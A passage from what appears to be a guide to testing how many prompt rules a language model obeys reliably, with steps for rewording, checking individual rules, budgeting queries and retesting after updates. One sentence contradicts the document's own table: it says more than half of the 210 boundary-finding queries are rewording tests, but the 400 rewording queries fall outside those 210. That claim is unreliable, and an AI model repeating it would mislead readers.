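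**5. Testing other wordings.** The tester writes five versions of the prompt, with different wording and the rules in a different order, and runs each version 40 times with nine rules and 40 times with ten. Suppose the five nine-rule versions pass 12, 19, 24, 29 and 33 times. Sampling error can't explain this range, so something besides the number of rules also affects the pass rate. The tester then checks which rules the model broke and whether one version was unclear.

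**6. Checking for consistent failures.** The tester runs each rule alone ten times. If the model breaks one rule every time, every prompt that contains it will fail. The apparent limit of nine or ten rules might then only reflect that rule's position in the list.

| Stage | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the range | 5 prompts × 10 samples | 50 |
| Confirm | 4 prompts × 40 samples | 160 |
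| Reword | 2 numbers of rules × 5 versions × 40 samples | 400 |
| Test each rule alone | 16 rules × 10 samples | 160 |
| Total | | 770 |

Finding and confirming the boundary takes 210 queries, whereas taking 40 samples at every number of rules from 1 to 16 takes 640. More than half of the 210 queries test reworded prompts, which is worthwhile if staff will write their own prompts. If a program always sends the same text, the tester can use fewer versions of the prompt.

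**7. Retesting after every update.** The tester saves the prompts, settings and checking program, and whenever the model changes, repeats the 40 samples at nine rules and the 40 at ten. Chance alone can make two 40-sample estimates differ by about 0.22, so the tester needs more samples to confirm a smaller change. *GardenBench* (2026) repeats the same prompts at the same time on different days to detect unannounced changes, and the shop could do the same with its 80 queries.
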